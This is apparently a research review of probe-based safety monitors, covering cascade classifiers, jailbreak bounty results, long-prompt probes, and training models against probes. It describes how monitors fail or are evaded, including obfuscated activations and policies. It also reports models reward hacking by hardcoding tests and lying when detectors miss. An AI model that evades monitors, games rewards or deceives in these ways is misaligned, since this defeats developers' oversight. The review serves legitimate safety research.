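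The rank correlation is indirect evidence because it covers the whole ordering of the attacks, while safety depends on the few that score lowest. The combination's better result is more direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weight for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure success, but equal weights did almost as well, so this choice cannot explain much of the gain.

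A second monitor has to be accurate as well as different from the first. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of strong commercial models and weaker open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07 on one dataset, but a majority vote of eleven models from both groups was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three commercial models alone. Anthropic's probe meets the accuracy requirement, since it did almost as well as the classifier it was paired with.

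Monitors that are independent on a fixed set of attacks may also stop being independent once people attack both together. If the earlier attempts targeted text classifiers, nobody yet had a reason to look for exchanges that a probe would miss. Anthropic could find out whether the monitors stay independent only by letting people attack the combined system.

### What red-teamers found

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers bounties of up to $35,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. The red-teamers had API access to the protected model and were given the test questions and grading rubrics. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The detail requirement matters because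 getting past the classifiers often made the model less accurate.

The table compares the final system with the three before it. Compute is relative to the separate classifiers, and the last column gives the share of real traffic that each system refused or would have refused.

| System | Compute | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
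| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, but no attack that answered all eight questions in the required detail. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust system they tested.

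The counts are too small to show that adding the probe made the cascade more robust. If the final system had the same underlying rate of vulnerabilities as the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would find one or none about 48% of the time. At the rate for the separate classifiers, the chance would be about 12%. These estimates treat attempts as independent, but red-teamers build on what worked before. The targets and payments also changed during the testing. The final system also had a slightly higher refusal rate than its two predecessors, so it did not improve on every measure.

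The test does support the more modest conclusion that a system costing an eighth as much was not obviously easier to evade. This may matter more to an operator than a gain in robustness, because the lower cost makes monitoring all traffic affordable.

Red-teamers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The same could happen to the final system. During development, Anthropic also discovered that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could let harmful requests through, even with a good classifier.

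### Google DeepMind's probes for long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to tell from harmless ones, because people who defend computer systems ask about the same techniques as attackers do. The probes read only the user's input, at a single layer halfway through the model. They trained the main set of probes on 3,175 examples, almost all single short prompts. In use, a prompt can run to a million tokens, and a harmful request may be a tiny part of it.

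Their linear baseline averages its scores over every token. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a million-token prompt, and those tokens score 10 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.999, barely above the −1 it would be without the request. In a 1,000-token prompt, the same 100 tokens would raise the average to 0.1.

Attention pooling tries to solve this by learning which tokens deserve weight. A small neural network first transforms the activation at each token j into a shorter list of numbers, y_j. The probe then computes a relevance q · y_j and a value v · y_j for each token, with learned weights q and v, and takes a weighted average of the values:

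A = Σ exp(q · y_j) · (v · y_j) / Σ exp(q · y_j)

The full probe adds up several such averages, each computed by a head with its own q and v. Both the transformation and the weighting are nonlinear, and the probe can learn to ignore irrelevant text. It also still takes little compute to run, because each head can update its average from two stored numbers as new tokens arrive.

Attention pooling can still fail when the irrelevant text is long enough. If 100 harmful tokens each have a relevance score of 5 and all the others score 0, the harmful ones receive 94% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 1.5% in a prompt of a million.

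Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe they call MultiMax, in which each head takes the highest value across the prompt's tokens instead of an average, so the length of the prompt no longer dilutes the signal. But a longer prompt also has more harmless tokens that could score high by accident, and in their tests some versions of MultiMax flagged long harmless prompts far too often.

As a compromise, they selected a design that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. If one harmless token scores 5 and its nine neighbours score −1, the window averages −0.4 when the weights are equal. Ten harmful tokens in a row still produce a high score, however long the prompt is. Anthropic's smoothing serves the same purpose.

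The table shows results for some of the classifiers. The generated attacks are disguised harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. Weighted error combines false alarms and misses across all test sets and weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Generated attacks missed | Weighted error |
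|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1% | 29% | 3% | 36% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 31% | 5% | 45% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 0.7% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% | 2.0% |

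The selected probe missed 3% of long attacks, compared with 88% for ordinary attention pooling, even though its training data contained no long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions. After trying about 2,500 designs, it produced a probe that also uses extreme values across the tokens and has a weighted error of 2.5%. The difference from the selected probe's error could be due to chance.

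The comparison is probably unfair to the linear probe. On a set of standard classification tasks with a different model, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, while logistic regression, another linear method, reached about 0.95 in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. Their best nonlinear probes reached about 0.98, so the advantage over a well-trained linear probe was much smaller on these tasks. Better training would not fix the problem with long prompts, however, because averaging over a million tokens would still dilute a short request.

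### The cascade with Gemini, and what still got through

Kramár and colleagues also combined their probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it as harmful if the score is above the upper one, and sends only the prompts in between to Gemini. The combination beat Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Gemini, and it rose when more did. The exact ranking is uncertain because the error bars are wide and Kramár and colleagues chose the best settings using the test data.

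According to one passage in the paper, a probe outperforms every language model, but in the main results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly outperform all the probes. The probes' advantage is their cost, which is lower by a factor of more than 10,000.

A probe can have a low weighted error and still miss many attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of the generated attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, so using it to back up the probe doesn't fully solve the problem. The probe also flagged 7% of short, legitimate security questions and 11% of longer, harmless security conversations, and Flash flagged about 14% and 20%.

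Gemini 2.5 Pro, which generated the attacks, was also a fairly weak attacker, and a patient person might well do better. It wrote each attack in a single attempt, with a prompt that an automated search had improved but without feedback from the monitor on that attempt. Kramár and colleagues had first tried several rounds of feedback and found that they did no better than the same number of fresh attempts. To rule out attacks that were merely harmless, they checked that the model's answers were as harmful as those of a version without safety training.

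One linear probe, which took the maximum of a running average of recent scores, missed only 14% of the generated attacks. But it also flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn security conversations, so its low miss rate doesn't show that it was more robust.

### How the two designs compare

The companies' headline numbers can't be used to judge which design is stronger, because the tests differed. Anthropic tested for weapons information and set its thresholds to give a 0.1% refusal rate on ordinary conversations. Google DeepMind tested for cyberattacks, where harmful and harmless requests are much more alike, and chose thresholds to minimize a weighted error. The two companies also used attacks from different sources.

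The two systems still differ in ways that would matter to an evader. Anthropic's probe reads the model's answer as well as the request, and Bailey and colleagues found that probes on the answer were harder to evade. Google DeepMind's published design monitors only the request, so it has to predict from the prompt alone what the model will say. In doubtful cases, Anthropic's probe score keeps more than half the weight in the final decision. At Google DeepMind, the language model alone determines the outcome once the probe's score is inconclusive, so any separate evidence from the probe is discarded. But a very high probe score is enough to flag a prompt there, whereas Anthropic's probe cannot trigger a refusal until the classifier has given its score.

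Reading one layer made experiments easier for Google DeepMind, which could save the activations to disk once and reuse them for thousands of designs. Anthropic, which read all layers, found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to move that much data. Perhaps for this reason, neither company tested the other's main idea. Kramár and colleagues list the missing comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation.

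Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) later filled part of this gap in *Telling FIBS*. They trained four kinds of probe to recognize statements that a model has reason to believe are false, then tested whether the probes could detect an AI agent pursuing a hidden side task. Two kinds scored six layers separately and averaged the results, one using linear probes and the other small neural networks. The other two took all six layers together as input, along with many more tokens. On most of the larger models, all four scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another. But on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the joint designs reached 0.98, the averaged neural networks 0.94 and the averaged linear probes 0.89.

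Nonlinearity alone seems to have helped on Kimi K3, since the two separate designs read the same activations. The further gain from joint reading is harder to interpret, because those probes also had more tokens to work with. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that more training data kept helping up to about 153,000 examples, while Cunningham and colleagues saw no benefit from using more than a quarter of theirs. The difference may come from the variety of the data or from the task. The agents were not trying to evade the probes, so a higher AUROC here is only weak evidence of how well the designs would work against agents that were.

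Anthropic goes further in its summary, describing probes as harder to fool. The red-teaming is consistent with that claim for people who can reach the model only through its interface, although it did not test the probe separately. But the results from Bailey and colleagues rule out the claim for an evader with full access to the model.

When a model is trained to evade a monitor, how the monitor pools its scores can matter a great deal. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found in *RL-Obfuscation* that monitors that pooled signals over a whole response held up better than those that judged it token by token. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* that mixing monitor architectures can also help, but they doubt the protection would last against a model that had gained the ability to evade monitors without being trained for it.

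## Supervised fine-tuning against probes, checked with held-out probes

After a developer fine-tunes a model to lower a probe's score, a low score is only weak evidence that the model has improved, because the model may have learned to evade the probe instead. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Largely for this reason, some safety researchers think developers should never train on a model's internal states.

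A held-out monitor is a partial answer because training does not directly optimise against it, so it may still detect the behaviour if the behaviour continues. How well this works depends on how different the two monitors are. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten linear probes on separate sets of 500 answers each. The probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, compared with about 0 for random directions. If two such probes have weights scaled to length 1, moving an activation by one unit along the first probe's direction changes the second probe's score by about a quarter of a unit. The second probe is therefore a useful check, but training against the first is likely to weaken the second too.

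### Gone, stale or unreadable

A developer can learn more by refitting the probe and by measuring the behaviour directly from the model's outputs. Three outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | Behaviour in outputs | Old probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is gone | Rare | Seldom raises an alarm | May still recognize the behaviour in other texts |
| The old probe is stale | Continues | Misses it | Detects it |
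| No probe can read it | Continues | Misses it | Misses it |

A probe can become stale because its scores shift. Suppose harmful answers score 3 on average, harmless ones score −3, and the threshold is 0. If training lowers every score by 4, the averages become −1 and −7. The ranking, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same, but the probe now misses most harmful answers. A threshold of −4 would fix this without changing the probe's weights.

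Such shifts also happen when nobody trains against the probe. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed while replacing models with updated versions. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts returned the rate to its target without new labels.

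A new threshold is not enough, however, if the direction that separates harmful from harmless activations has changed. Such changes are also common after ordinary fine-tuning. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of probe on two open-weight models. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of the probes, depending on the method, lost at least 0.05 AUROC. Fewer than 4% lost that much after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In a sample of 42 cases, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. A drop in a held-out probe's accuracy therefore does not prove obfuscation. To attribute the drop to training against a probe, a developer needs a control model that had the same fine-tuning without the probe.

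Training can also remove information from the activations. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which concerns explanations of activations rather than safety monitoring, one training method removed content that the probe could not already recover. Retrained probes also lost accuracy. But a retrained probe's failure shows only that this probe could not find the information. A nonlinear probe, a probe on another layer, or one trained on more data might still find it.

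A high AUROC from a refitted probe also can't establish whether the behaviour has stopped, because a model can represent something without acting on it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two groups well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Similarly, a model may recognize harmful text without being inclined to write any.

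### Reducing toxicity in a small model

Wehner and Fritz used all these checks on a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset. A separate text classifier labelled the responses as toxic or not, and they trained linear probes to predict these labels from the activations at layer 20, averaged over the response.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example texts. Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma on 10,000 toxic comments, as a developer might when using unfiltered data from the internet, and added a penalty to limit the damage:

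L = L_LM + λ · p

L_LM is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, p is the probability of toxicity that the frozen probe assigns, and λ, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The training algorithm had full access to the probe's weights.

Their other method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Gemma wrote five answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and either a probe or the text classifier chose the least and most toxic ones. The loss for each pair is

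loss = −log σ(β · (r⁺ − r⁻))

where r⁺ is the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model is than the original to write the better answer, r⁻ is the same for the worse answer, and β is 0.1. The probe only selects the answers here, so the algorithm has no access to its weights.

For each method, Wehner and Fritz compared training with one probe to training with ten. They also had two held-out probes and afterwards trained two new probes on the model's activations. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC.

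| Training | Signal | Toxic answers | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | No probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised | 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised | 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preference | Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference | 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
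| Preference | 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic answers to 22% or 23% of prompts. Supervised training on toxic comments raised this to 38%, or 35% with the probe penalty. The test had 100 prompts, so the penalty changed the count by three answers, which could easily be due to chance. In a separate set of runs with ten probes, the rates were 37%, 36%, 32% and 34% for λ values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, compared with 40% without a penalty. These lower rates may reflect a real but small effect.

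The supervised runs show a little evasion at most. When training used one probe, that probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 in the run without a penalty, and refitting raised it to 0.973. Wehner and Fritz suspect that training lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless answers. If so, a lower threshold would restore much of the probe's accuracy. AUROC doesn't measure how many toxic answers the old threshold would have missed.

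Preference training reduced toxicity much more, and the training probes remained accurate. Surprisingly, the held-out probes did worst when the text classifier had chosen the answers. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model must preserve the features a probe detects to learn the probe's preferences. This is speculative, since the algorithm received only pairs of texts in both cases. Another possible explanation is that the classifier-trained model gave the fewest toxic answers, which left fewer toxic examples for training and testing probes. If the refitted probes again used 500 answers, only about 55 would have been toxic.

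Small samples might also explain why refitted probes did worse than held-out ones in all three preference runs. A probe trained on the current activations should do at least as well as an old one. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when a developer can refit probes, because refitting recovers high accuracy. The supervised run with one probe is consistent with this conclusion, but in the preference run with one probe, refitting recovered no accuracy.

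The benefit of ensembles is just as uncertain. Using ten probes instead of one raised the held-out AUROC from 0.938 to 0.994 in preference training but barely changed it in supervised training (0.943 compared with 0.947). Neither method produced less toxicity with ten probes than with one. Each result comes from a single training run, and Wehner and Fritz caution that the measurements are noisy. They also could not tell whether preference training had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic answers.

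*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) also found, in a larger experiment, that preference training against a detector can work. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, with simulated labellers who usually preferred a lie unless a probe caught it. DPO kept deceptive answers below 25% with realistically accurate probes, whereas reinforcement learning could produce models that lied in most of their answers. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference mainly to exploration, because DPO uses fixed answers, so the model cannot try new ones and find those the probe misses. They still recommend keeping another monitor out of training. Their experiment provides little evidence about obfuscated activations, since the reported probe scores come from the original model reading the trained model's answers.

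### Frozen and continuously updated probes

A developer could also refit the probe during training so that it tracks the model's changing activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compared refitting the probe with keeping it frozen. To reduce harmfulness, the researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct (an early open-weight model with little safety training) and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused harmful requests. To improve honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model.

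At each step, the model wrote answers to eight prompts of the bad kind and eight harmless or honest ones, and the probes scored every token. An update to an adapter then reduced the loss

L = L_probe + β · L_KL

For each token, L_probe sums max(0, 1 + z) over the probes, where z is a probe's score, then averages the sums over all tokens. A score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, a score of −0.5 adds 0.5, and a score of −1 or less adds nothing. The probe loss is therefore zero only when every probe places every token on the harmless side of its boundary by a margin of at least 1.

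L_KL is a KL penalty that applies only to ordinary, harmless exchanges, so it does not penalize the model for changing its original answers to harmful requests. The constant β was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models.

The researchers tested several kinds of probe, mainly a single linear probe and a set of 16 nonlinear ones that flags a token if any of the 16 does. They either froze the probes, kept training them after each model update, or discarded them each time and trained new ones from scratch. To update or replace the probes, they ran the same labelled texts through the current model to get new activations.

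With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates how usefully an answer helps with a harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell substantially when the probes were updated. The table shows the results on 40 harmful prompts from a separate test set and the best AUROC a refitted linear probe achieved at any layer.

| Probes used in training | Treatment | Mistral harmfulness | Llama harmfulness | Mistral refitted AUROC | Llama refitted AUROC |
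|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 1 linear | Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 1 linear | Updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 1 linear | Retrained | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 16 nonlinear | Frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 nonlinear | Updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 nonlinear | Retrained | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

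The frozen probes had become stale. Their scores for harmful and harmless answers fell together until both were below the threshold, but a refitted probe could still distinguish the two groups. Probes updated along with the model changed direction by up to about 90 degrees during training, so the original probe's direction can end up unrelated to the one that separates the groups.

Refitted probes were about equally accurate on models that had improved and on models that had merely evaded the probe. For the single linear probe on Llama, the AUROC was 0.90 in all three cases, while harmfulness ranged from 0.10 to 0.53, so a developer could not have distinguished these models using the refitted probe alone.

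Sixteen nonlinear probes did better than one linear probe when the researchers kept updating the probes, but on Llama the linear probe did better when the probes were retrained from scratch. On Mistral, changing the number of nonlinear probes from 1 to 64 made little difference to the trade-off between harmfulness and general ability. Refitting seems to matter much more than the number or type of probes.

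Training against updated probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The probes were trained on a different dataset, in which models lied because of an instruction, so the improvement carried over to a new situation. In the published examples, the trained model challenged false premises or admitted facts that the original model had denied.

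These honesty gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same 100 MASK prompts to select each model and to report its result. From up to 30 saved versions of each model, they chose the most honest one that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. With 100 prompts, the differences between the three kinds of probe could also be due to chance. The researchers did not test a frozen probe for honesty, so it is unclear whether updating the probe was necessary there.

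### How much monitoring survived

After training against updated probes, the researchers fitted new linear probes. These had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training. The researchers conclude that training against probes need not prevent later monitoring.

But their training put little direct pressure on what this test measures. The probe loss applied to the model's own new answers, while the refitted probes were trained and tested on labelled texts from the original datasets. A model could reduce the loss by writing different answers and still represent those texts much as before. A developer would want that outcome, but it makes the high AUROC less surprising. The AUROC also does not show that a probe would remain accurate if the model learned to keep misbehaving under continuous pressure.

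The probes may also respond to a topic rather than to harmful behaviour. When asked how to make a bomb, one trained model wrote a recipe for a "bomb" dessert, and a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The probe detected the concept, but an operator would consider an alarm on this response a false positive.

On other datasets, refitted harmfulness probes mostly did as well as before the model's training or slightly worse. Honesty was harder to monitor on MASK itself, where probes trained on the instructed lies had an AUROC of only 0.73 before the model's training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. The figure of 0.98 to 0.99 therefore applies to lies like those the probes were trained on, while the more realistic lies on which the model improved were hard to detect from the start.

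### What replaced the harmful answers

The probe loss penalizes bad activations but does not specify what a good answer is. The models trained against updated harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Sometimes they answered a harmless version of the question, or appeared to comply but gave nothing usable. Many answers, particularly from Mistral, were broken text, such as endless repetition or a list of numbers.

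Disrupted text lowers the harmfulness score because it is not harmful, but it is poor evidence that a model has become generally safer. The damage was fairly specific to harmful requests, though. The models kept most of their general ability and refused at most 6% of safe prompts that sounded dangerous. The honesty results don't have the problem of disrupted text, since the answers stayed coherent and relevant.

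The improvement held up against two standard jailbreak attacks. With 16 updated nonlinear probes, harmfulness under attack was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.07 for Llama. Neither attack took the training method into account, so the researchers say the tests cannot establish security. Bailey and colleagues' results are a good reason to expect worse results under adaptive attacks.

The improvement was also easy to undo. After the researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on 400 conversations with no harmful content, harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in the model trained against 16 updated nonlinear probes. It stayed near 0.12 in the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained to refuse. The further training may have overridden the small adapter, though the researchers did not test this. Whatever the cause, a developer would need to test the model again after every update.

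All three models were small by current standards, at 7 to 14 billion parameters, and training lasted only 30 to 50 steps. A more capable model trained for longer might learn to evade even an updated probe.

### When a held-out monitor fails too

Keeping a monitor out of training does not guarantee that it will keep working. The post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, from the research group Aether, tests Qwen3-8B on coding problems where it could cheat. The researchers penalized the model using one monitor and tracked several others, including probes and language models that read its answers. Training against weak language-model monitors made the probes less accurate, and training against a probe made the language-model monitors less accurate. Training against a strong language-model monitor seemed to improve most of the others.

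In one run, the AUROC of a strong monitor not used in training fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The model had started to praise all its code excessively, which raised the monitor's suspicion scores for honest answers without lowering them for cheating. The probes in the same run could no longer distinguish honest answers from cheating at all.

These probes scored the text using a frozen copy of the original model, so they became less accurate only because the text had changed. A held-out probe that reads the trained model's own activations would be exposed to changes in both the text and the activations. The tests covered one model and one task, with wide margins of error, so they are not enough to predict which monitors will fail together.

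More often, held-out monitors gave cheating lower scores but could still distinguish it from honest work. A developer could then restore much of the monitors' value by resetting the threshold, as Shire and Kim did after ordinary updates. Checking several times during training would reveal a decline sooner. But if the developer uses these checks to decide which runs to stop and which versions to keep, they will favour models that score well on the held-out monitor, and the monitor will gradually become part of the training signal.

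## Reinforcement learning against a deception detector

In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm usually receives only the probe's score, not how each weight affects it. The model writes its own answers, a program rewards them, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The model can therefore find ways to earn reward that nobody put in its training data, including reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. A developer can try to discourage hacking by subtracting a probe's score from the reward, but the model may then learn to hack in ways the probe misses.

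### A coding task with three outcomes

Most earlier experiments on this problem rewarded models directly for harmful output. To study a more realistic case, Taufeeque and colleagues built a coding environment at the research organization FAR.AI for *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). According to a review post by a member of Aether, *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026), the model has to write a Python function and can see the test case that will grade it. Because the reward also favours short answers, hardcoding the test case earns the most reward. For example, if the test checks that a sorting function turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], a hardcoded function just returns [1, 2, 3].

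A probe trained to recognize deception scores each answer. In simplified form, training maximizes the average of

R_task(y) − α · s(y) − β · KL

where R_task(y) is the task reward for answer y and s(y) is the probe's score. The last term is the KL penalty, measured here against the original model. The developer chooses α and β, the strengths of the two penalties.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. They use "policy" in the usual reinforcement learning sense, to mean a model's way of choosing its outputs. A developer can tell the outcomes apart by having the original model read the trained model's answers and applying the same probe to both models' activations.

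| Outcome | Output | Probe score in the trained model | Probe score in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | Honest | Low | Low |
| Obfuscated activations | Deceptive | Low | High |
| Obfuscated policy | Deceptive | Low | Low |

If a model has obfuscated activations, its text still triggers the probe when run through the original model, so training must have changed how the model processes that text. Text from an obfuscated policy gets a low score in both the original and the trained model. The probe cannot distinguish an obfuscated policy from an honest one, so the developer also needs a separate check on the output, such as tests the model has not seen. A model can show both kinds of obfuscation at once.

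### Why the penalty acts on the text

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a probe penalty in the reward creates an incentive for obfuscated policies but not for obfuscated activations. Their argument covers policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that developers now generally use for reinforcement learning on language models. One common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

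1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. Each answer receives one number as its reward, after any penalties.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It changes the weights so that the above-average answers become more likely and the others less likely.

In this invented example, α is 1 and the KL penalty is left out.

| Answer | Task reward | Probe score | Total reward | Difference from average |
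|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes the test | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.475 |
| Honest, fails the test | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.525 |
| Hardcoded, high probe score | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.325 |
| Hardcoded, low probe score | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.375 |

The update raises the probability of the honest working answer and of the hardcoded answer that the probe missed. It lowers the probability of the third answer, but it contains no information about how the model could have written that answer with different activations.

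The mathematics makes this precise. The model's weights affect the average reward in two ways: they determine how likely each answer is, and they determine the activations that the probe reads. Leaving out the KL penalty again, the full gradient of the average reward J is

∇J = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y)] − α · E[∇s(y)]

where R(y) is the total reward, π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, E is the average over the model's answers, and ∇ is the rate of change as the weights change. Policy-gradient methods compute only the first term. The second measures how the score of a fixed answer would change with the weights, so it is the one that would directly teach the model to write the same text with harmless-looking activations. Fine-tuning that differentiates through a probe includes a term of this second kind.

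Training can still obfuscate the activations indirectly, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations, so every update changes both. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes considers a related design in which a probe feeds into the reward. He notes that if the system happens to deceive without triggering the probe, a policy gradient will make it do so more often, and that if partial evasion earns partial reward, the system may learn to evade the probe gradually. The theory therefore rules out a direct push towards obfuscated activations, but only experiments can show whether they appear anyway.

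### Drift without a penalty

Taufeeque and colleagues found obfuscated activations in the coding environment, with or without a probe penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed the activations enough to make the probes unreliable, an effect they call representation drift. According to the Aether review, adding the penalty did not increase the drift.

Some drift is expected, since ordinary fine-tuning can also make probes less accurate. But the model's view of hardcoding also seems to have changed. The Aether review reports that models called hardcoding acceptable in 10% to 40% of responses before training and in 45% to 65% afterwards. Over the same training, the AUROC of general deception probes on hardcoded answers fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. If a model has come to treat hardcoding as a legitimate solution, its activations may no longer resemble those it has when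 it lies. A low probe score would then accurately reflect how the model represents its answer, but it would not help a developer catch the hardcoding.

A new probe trained on examples of hardcoding after the reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 1.00. But the probes that fell to between 0.38 and 0.66 included some that were also trained after the reinforcement learning, on general examples of deception. The developer therefore needed labelled examples of the particular behaviour, which are easy to get in a test environment but may not exist for a hack that nobody has noticed.

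### Settings that produced honest models

Strengthening both penalties made honest policies more likely. A larger α reduces the reward for deceptive answers that the probe detects. A larger β helps because the original model was honest, so hardcoded answers and the unusual text of obfuscated policies were both improbable under it, and moving towards either is penalised more heavily. The Aether review reports that with both penalties high enough, honest models passed all the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to hack. This held for all four models in the study. Retraining the probe during reinforcement learning made little difference, unlike in the fine-tuning experiments with continuously updated probes.

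This evidence suggests that a developer could prevent evasion without reducing task success, at least where the model can find honest solutions. The developer could not use a low probe score to confirm that the penalties were high enough, because obfuscated policies often scored lower than honest ones by the end of training.

A KL penalty can also reduce reward hacking without a probe. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applied one only to the model's predictions on the prompt, leaving its answers unconstrained. Across three tasks, this kept reward hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy on the real task stayed the same or improved. The paper links reward hacking to changes in how a model represents the prompt. That fits the drift in the coding environment, where the model's attitude to the task changed along with its answers.

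### Detector recall and the choice of algorithm

Cundy and Gleave found that the KL penalty also mattered in their experiment with simulated labellers. A linear probe, trained on 5% of about 65,000 answer pairs, flagged suspected lies for careful review. Undetected lies were valued at 2, truthful answers at 1 and detected lies at −1. The simulated labellers tended to prefer the answer with the higher value, and chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

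They then trained models on these preferences with either GRPO or DPO. For GRPO, they first trained a separate reward model to predict the preferences. The table shows how often the resulting models lied.

| Algorithm | Detector recall | KL coefficient | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | Default (0.1) | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | Default (0.1) | 93% |
| GRPO | About 70% | Below 0.05 | About 90% |
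| DPO | 82% | Default | 15% |
| DPO | About 90% | All values tested | Below 10% |

The models trained with GRPO switched from mostly honest to mostly deceptive over a narrow range of recall, which the paper places at different points between 60% and 75%. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lied in 22% of its answers, usually because the prompt described it as compromised or because the lie was harmless. DPO, with deception rates of up to 25%, therefore did not always improve on the original model.

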